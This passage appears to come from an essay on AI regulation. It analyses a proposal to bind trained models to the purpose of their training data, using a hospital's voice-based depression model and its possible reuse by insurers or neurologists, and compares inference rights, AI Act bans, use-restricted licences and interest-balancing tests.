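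Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this duty to trace a dataset's origin "backward accountability". It begins when someone starts to train a model, so a company may still store anonymised data without tracing its origin. Suppose the hospital gives its anonymised recordings to a university, which passes them to a data broker, which sells them to the insurer. Today the hospital's purpose binds nobody once the recordings are anonymised. Under the proposal, the insurer would have to trace the recordings back to the hospital before training, and would discover that it could not use them to set premiums. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier put the burden on whoever trains the model because neither the patients nor the callers could follow such a chain.

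The developer must also look ahead:

1. Before training, it assesses how people could reuse the finished model, including in ways it does not intend.
2. If it finds a high-risk reuse, it registers the model with a central authority, which documents it in a public database.
3. If it wants to publish the weights of a registered model, it waits for the authority's decision. The authority can permit publication or require hosted access.
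4. If it publishes the weights, it publishes its risk assessment with them, and everyone who uses, modifies or republishes the model must keep to the stated purpose.

The hospital would have to register its depression model, even though it built the model for doctors, because employers and insurers could use it for purposes that the AI Act lists as high-risk. A retinal model that predicts heart attacks would also have to be registered, as would almost any capable language model, so the authority would need a large staff to decide on each release. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest building on the AI Act's database of high-risk systems and giving oversight to the Commission's AI Office. They presented the same plan in a 2025 talk announced by the University of Oxford.

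With hosted access, the hospital would keep the weights and be responsible for admitting only clients whose use fitted the model's purpose. Independent researchers could still examine the model for risks. But the hospital would see only a recording and the client's own account of why it wanted a score. A client can also copy a hosted model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes many datasets and models, including GPT4All, that developers made this way from OpenAI's services, against its terms. An insurer posing as a clinic could probably copy the depression model with less effort, because the model returns only a score.

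Hosted access also leaves the host in full control of the model. This is a minor drawback if the host is a public hospital, but a serious one if it is a large technology company, since Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to limit the power of such companies.

Parts of the plan had been proposed before. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) recommended that product owners, IT staff and programmers meet at the design stage to list all the purposes a system could serve, and that systems without an identified purpose stay in a sandbox or laboratory. That recommendation applied within a single company, whereas Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the purpose to bind everyone who later obtains the model.

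### Two reuses of the depression model

The insurer's screening of callers is the reuse that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier most want to prevent. A more sympathetic case would be neurologists at another hospital who want to adapt the depression model to detect Parkinson's disease, which often makes speech quieter and more monotonous. Depression can flatten a voice too, so the model may already respond to the right features. The neurologists would fine-tune it on recordings from their own patients, with the patients' consent.

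The main rule excludes the insurer, because the patients gave their recordings for clinical research and better psychiatric treatment. Read literally, it also excludes the neurologists, since Parkinson's disease is not a psychiatric illness. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also give "medical care" as an example of a model's purpose, which would allow the Parkinson's test but not insurance pricing. The result depends on how broadly the first hospital described its aim, which gives hospitals a good reason to describe their aims broadly.

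Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier have not settled whether a new purpose must match the original one or need only be compatible with it. Their project page uses the word "compatible" in the rule for datasets but not in the rule for models. They reject the GDPR's five factors for judging compatibility as too vague and too permissive, and prefer the European Health Data Space's lists of permitted and prohibited purposes. Such a list would probably favour the neurologists, because it permits health research in general without separating psychiatry from neurology.

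### Three reasons for the rule

The argument for purpose limitation for models can be set out like this:

1. People who give data for a purpose reasonably expect models trained on it to serve that purpose, and may stop giving data if organisations disappoint them.
2. Whoever holds a model that predicts personal information about anyone has power over other people, even before using it.
3. Applying such a model to a person can violate that person's privacy, although nobody has leaked or stolen anything.
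4. Existing law regulates the training data and the use of the model but leaves the transfer of anonymous weights free.
5. Therefore the law should bind the model to the purpose of its training data.

#### Trust

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier apply the argument from trust to data that people give voluntarily and to data that the law makes available, such as the records that German public health insurers must supply for research. They add that researchers have exemptions from the GDPR's ordinary rules, and argue that in return, models and anonymised datasets produced by research should be used only for research.

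They offer no figures for the fall in participation they fear. The Australian genetic screening project gives them some support, since only about a third of its participants allowed commercial organisations to use their samples. But those participants were choosing between kinds of user and broad fields of research. Most people who gave a voice recording to help psychiatric patients would presumably not feel betrayed by a test for Parkinson's disease. Trust is therefore a good reason to stop the insurer, but a poor one for holding every model to the exact purpose of its data.

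#### Power

One can object that possessing a model harms nobody. Ruschemeier came close to this objection when she told Heise that a liberal society allows everything the state has no justification for prohibiting. She said that nobody can derive a general harm from anonymised data and that there is no constitutional basis for regulating such data. This seems to conflict with a rule on anonymised datasets, but the two positions are compatible if the duty applies only to training a model. She suggested obliging large technology companies to train only on data whose origin they know and can prove, though she was "not particularly hopeful".

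In *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) give an updated German account of the proposal to bind models to a purpose. They compare AI models with environmental hazards, where the law limits what powerful companies may do before damage occurs. In their view, the case for restricting a model is stronger when it could affect more people or more important interests. They would consider who holds the model, how easily it could spread and whom its reuse could hurt, and give less weight to its provider's intended use.

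They also write that AI's benefits are still speculative in most fields while its harms are proven. That is too sweeping, especially for medicine, and the harm in their main example is hypothetical. But the comparison with environmental law does not depend on this claim, since a regulator can restrict a hazard without denying that it is useful.

#### Privacy

The GDPR and the AI Act both apply when the insurer runs the model on a caller, so rules on use arguably already cover the harm. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that these rules come too late, because they leave enforcement largely to people who can seldom refuse consent or prove a breach.

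In one of their examples, a model estimates the risk of hepatitis B from people's use of social media. A company builds it into a larger system that outputs only whether to invite an applicant to a job interview, so the estimate stays hidden. Rejected applicants would find it hard to prove that the company had used the hepatitis model.

An inspector enforcing a purpose limit would face the same difficulty, because someone must still find out what the hiring system contains. The proposal helps by requiring the company to document where its models and data came from, so an inspector could act on missing records. But lawmakers could impose that requirement without adopting the rest of the proposal.

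The three reasons do not all support the same rule. The argument from trust is about the patients, who care what happens to a model built from their voices. The arguments from power and privacy are about everyone the model could judge, and it makes no difference to someone calling the insurer whether the model came from a hospital or from the insurer's own archive.

### Models without a single purpose

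A large language model breaks both rules. Its developer wants to sell it for as many uses as possible, and its training data includes text that people wrote for many different reasons. Nobody can establish those reasons for text gathered from the whole web. Where the reason is obvious, it will rarely be compatible with training a model. For example, people who answer repair questions on a forum are not usually doing so to train a chatbot.

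Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept part of this consequence. They want purpose limitation to apply to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, which they say would rule out models open to any purpose. They would have a democratic process list the permitted purposes, the organisations involved and the acceptable settings, rather than rely on the uses that providers declare.

This is consistent, but it would probably prohibit the most capable chatbots in their present form, and the example of a hospital's depression model does little to justify that. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter does not gain power over strangers, even if the same chatbot could help an employer assess them. One possible reply is that the developer still holds that power, but hosted access with rules for customers would be more proportionate than a ban.

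Lawmakers could instead let developers register a very broad purpose. *AI Model Registries* (2024) notes that official registers of medical devices, pesticides, chemicals and clinical trials already require entries to state an intended use, which helps administrators anticipate risks. The paper acknowledges that uses are harder to define for AI but still considers a simple entry worthwhile, such as "This model generates strings of text based on prompts". An authority could use such entries to keep track of models, but they would be too broad to show that anyone had used a model beyond its purpose.

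### Weights that anyone can download

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would still allow developers to publish weights. They think their rule would make open publication more acceptable, because everyone who downloaded a model would have to respect its purpose. They criticise the AI Act's exemptions for open models, which in their view encourage companies to publish weights to avoid compliance costs. Their example is Mixtral 8x7B, which a French start-up released in December 2023, soon after the announcement of the exemptions. The company must have trained the model before then, so the exemptions could only have influenced the decision to release it.

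But published weights work equally well for people who ignore the purpose. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) argues similarly that licences and access restrictions cannot prevent others from feeding released data to any AI system they choose. The paper proposes recoding each item so that only one designated model can use it. In its tests, the recoded items resisted attempts to reconstruct the originals, even by attackers who had trained on many examples. However, the method does not restrict what the designated model is used for, so an insurer with a copy could use that model for any purpose.

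A legal rule can be useful without catching everyone who breaks it. Authorities are unlikely to find a programmer who adapts the depression model at home, but the reuses that worry Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier most involve insurers and employers, which have offices and auditors and could be hurt by penalties. Mühlhoff told Heise that the GDPR's maximum fine of 4% of annual turnover was a sensible benchmark, provided that authorities enforced the rules.

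### Useful reuse and who decides on it

In 2013, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt raised an objection to purpose limitation that is also relevant to models. If big data is valuable because it reveals patterns that nobody could foresee, then people cannot know in advance which uses it will make possible, and a rule that requires them to name those uses rests on a false premise. The neurologists' request is a good example, since the psychiatric researchers had no reason to think of Parkinson's disease.

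Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that they want to regulate trained models, not the exploration of data. Basic research would count as a valid purpose, so researchers could look for unexpected patterns and build models to test them. Only someone who wanted to use such a model in practice for another purpose would need a new review. Under this proposal, the neurologists could investigate whether the model detects Parkinson's disease, but would need approval before using it on patients in ordinary care.

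The reply is only partly successful, because the proposal's rule on datasets does restrict what people may do with data. A telephone company that had kept anonymised calls to check the quality of its lines could not train a commercial health model on them, however promising the patterns. A review would also add work. A diagnostic test already has to satisfy the law on medical devices, and a small hospital might abandon a useful project if it also had to defend the origin of a model that someone else had trained. A list that approved all medical reuses of medical models in advance would remove most of this burden.

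Isabel Hahn suggested a different test in 2021, based on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Hahn thought this could help authorities enforce purpose limitation more strictly against companies with great power over data, by showing how a reuse violates people's expectations. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that the test protects the people in the training data, whereas an anonymous model contains no information about them. Still, if lawmakers applied the idea to models, it would distinguish the two reuses, because the Parkinson's test would keep the model in healthcare and the insurer's use would take it out.

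Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want a democratically legitimate institution to decide which purposes are allowed, with affected groups taking part. Under their proposal, an EU supervisory body would issue guidelines. They would not leave the choice to patients, because a patient who consents is in effect deciding for everyone the model might later be used to judge. They do not trust providers to decide either. They also criticise the AI Act for leaving important questions to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which lack a democratic mandate.

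Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that this is not radical, since the European Health Data Space already lists permitted and prohibited purposes. But that list covers only one sector, and the regulation took nearly three years to pass after the Commission proposed it. People would disagree more about a list for policing, advertising or education. A democratic body might also approve uses that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would dislike, such as a model that looks for benefit fraud in the health records of people on low incomes. They recognise that predictive models increase the state's power over citizens as well as companies'. They rely on the principle of proportionality to restrain the body, but leave the detailed criteria for a separate paper.

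### Other ways to stop the insurer

#### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt focus on the person a model assesses. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they argued that European data protection law gives people considerable control over the data they provide but little over the conclusions others draw from it. Their proposed right would cover high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or could damage a person's reputation, are hard to verify, and are used to make important decisions.

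Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could challenge the inference afterwards.

The insurer's depression score would qualify as a high-risk inference. The insurer might be able to show that depression affects the cost of claims and that its model is reasonably accurate. It would have more trouble justifying a psychiatric assessment of a customer who calls to change an address. The Parkinson's test would be easy to justify if it were accurate, because patients would come to be examined and a neurologist could check the result.

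The right protects callers better than purpose limitation for models in one respect, because it applies wherever the model came from. For the same reason, it gives the psychiatric patients no say over what happens to a model trained on their voices. It also does nothing until someone plans to use the model on a person, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to intervene earlier. The duty to justify an inference in advance partly addresses their worry about hidden estimates, because it applies even if the applicant never finds out about the estimate. But an authority would still have to discover that an organisation had ignored it.

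#### Outright bans

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier regard it as the only specific legal limit on the purposes for which people may create and use models. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Heise mentions a company that offers software to detect depression in job applicants from their voices. In its guidelines on the bans, the European Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly and gives a system for detecting depression in the workplace as an example of a prohibited use.

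This ban does not cover the insurer, because its callers are customers, not employees. The closest other ban is the one on social scoring, which prohibits ranking people over time by their behaviour or by predicted personal characteristics if this leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting. This resembles purpose limitation, but it concerns the data of the person ranked, not the data used to train the model. The insurer would reply that health is relevant to life insurance. It could add that the Act classes the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk, which implies that lawmakers did not mean to prohibit it. The Act does not ban the Parkinson's test either.

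A ban is easy to understand and needs no register. It also fits Ruschemeier's view that the state must justify each restriction, but lawmakers have to foresee the harmful use. Purpose limitation for models instead forbids any use outside the original purpose until someone approves it, which would stop the insurer today but might also stop the neurologists.

#### Licences with use restrictions

A developer can also forbid certain uses in a licence. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are standard terms that let people download, modify and share a model but prohibit a list of uses. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions. Mühlhoff told Heise that publishers of open data should do something similar by using licences that include a purpose limit.

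The list of uses can produce odd results. The RAIL terms under which developers released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 prohibit discriminating against or harming people on the basis of predicted personal characteristics, which would probably cover the insurer. They also prohibit providing medical advice and interpreting medical results. Publishing the hospital's depression model under these terms would have excluded the Parkinson's test and arguably the hospital's own use. A hospital would write a different list, such as one that allowed only healthcare.

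Meta publishes its Llama models for others to adapt, under terms that prohibit inferring health information about people without the rights and consents that the law requires. This adds little to existing law. An insurer that obtained valid consent from its callers could comply, as could the neurologists.

*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) comes closer to purpose limitation for models. It advises researchers to release models under licences that match the conditions on which they obtained the data, and it advises against deploying models derived from research data as anything more than research prototypes, especially commercially. This would rule out the insurer's use, but the neurologists would also have to stop at the prototype, so patients might never benefit from a test that worked.

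The evidence on compliance is discouraging. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (2026) examined 45 open-source projects in areas that the AI Act treats as high-risk, and 25 of them appeared to break the terms of a model they used. Some automated decisions with models that were not meant for this, and others used models in fields that the terms excluded, such as healthcare or finance. All the apparent violations involved proprietary models, mainly because most of the open-weight models had no such terms to break. The sample is small and deliberately drawn from sensitive fields, so this rate does not describe open-source software in general. Companies that keep their code private have even less reason to worry about discovery than these developers, who published theirs.

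Enforcement is weak too. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* found that developers had suspended some accounts but had not sought damages or an injunction in court over such terms. It also doubts that copyright protects weights, and if it doesn't, a licence has little to cover. The hospital could still sue the insurer for breach of contract if the two had signed one. But the patients could not normally enforce that contract, and in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example the hospital itself chooses to sell the model, so a voluntary licence protects patients only from buyers whom the hospital wants to restrict.

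#### Weighing interests instead of purposes

Some scholars would replace purpose limitation rather than extend it. In *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* (2016), Moerel and Prins proposed a single test of legitimate interest instead. An organisation would have to show at each stage, from collecting data to using, reusing and destroying it, that its interest justified the effects on the people concerned. They thought this would protect people better than a purpose stated in a notice that few read.

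Tal Zarsky argued in *Incompatible* (2017) that the existing rule could be expensive or even impossible to follow, because a company that analyses big data would have to tell people about future analyses and monitor itself to stay within them. He expected that either companies would make much of the GDPR irrelevant in practice or Europe would analyse data less efficiently, without necessarily gaining more privacy. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's description of purpose limitation as toothless fits the first prediction fairly well.

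They answer that the principle and big data are incompatible only if one sees the GDPR mainly as a way to enable big data, a view that neglects its role in protecting fundamental rights. Funta and Kohlenz take a middle position. They read the GDPR's compatibility test as "a constrained flexibility mechanism rather than a deregulatory gateway", so companies may change their purposes but must justify each change. They treat training, validating and applying a model as separate stages, each of which may involve a new purpose.

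A test of interests would readily allow the Parkinson's test because its benefit is clear and its risks are small. The insurer would have to weigh lower costs against its callers' interest in keeping their mental health private, and a fair weighing would probably go against the insurer. The test of interests has an advantage here because it considers the callers, while the GDPR's five factors consider only the people whose data is reused. But the insurer would do the weighing itself, which is also Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's objection to the compatibility test. The test of interests would also leave the sale of the model unregulated unless lawmakers extended it to anonymous weights.

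### Origin and use

Another case separates rules based on a model's origin from rules based on its use. Suppose the insurer trains its own depression model and buys nothing from the hospital. It tells customers that it will record their calls to set premiums, obtains their consent, and trains the model on the recordings and the customers' later claims.

| Approach | Insurer uses the hospital's model | Neurologists adapt it for Parkinson's disease | Insurer trains its own model on its customers' calls |
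|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation for models | Forbidden | Allowed if the purpose is "medical care"; needs review if it is psychiatric care | Allowed unless the authority rejects the purpose |
| Right to reasonable inferences | Forbidden unless the insurer can justify the inference | Allowed if accurate | Forbidden unless the insurer can justify the inference |
| AI Act bans | Probably not banned | Not banned | Probably not banned |
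| Stable Diffusion's RAIL terms | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | No licence applies |
| Llama's terms | Allowed with valid consent | Allowed with valid consent | No licence applies |
| Test of interests | Probably fails, but the insurer judges itself | Allowed | Probably fails, but the insurer judges itself |

The insurer's own model satisfies both of Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's original rules, because the insurer collected the data for pricing and uses the model for pricing. Their German paper also requires a model's purpose to be legitimate, which would let the authority refuse. But the callers' protection would then come from the authority's judgement about insurance, not from the link between the model and its data. Lawmakers could achieve the same by prohibiting insurers from using inferred mental illness to set premiums, much as the European Health Data Space does for data obtained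 through a permit. Such a ban would apply to every insurer and would not restrict the neurologists.

A psychiatric patient would not benefit if the hospital sold the model to a company that used it to choose which advertisements to show depressed people. Lawmakers could also ban that use once they learned of it. But the patient's objection is that the hospital asked for a recording to improve psychiatric care and then let someone use the resulting model for something else. Of the approaches compared here, only purpose limitation for models gives that objection legal force without relying on the hospital to write a restriction into a contract.
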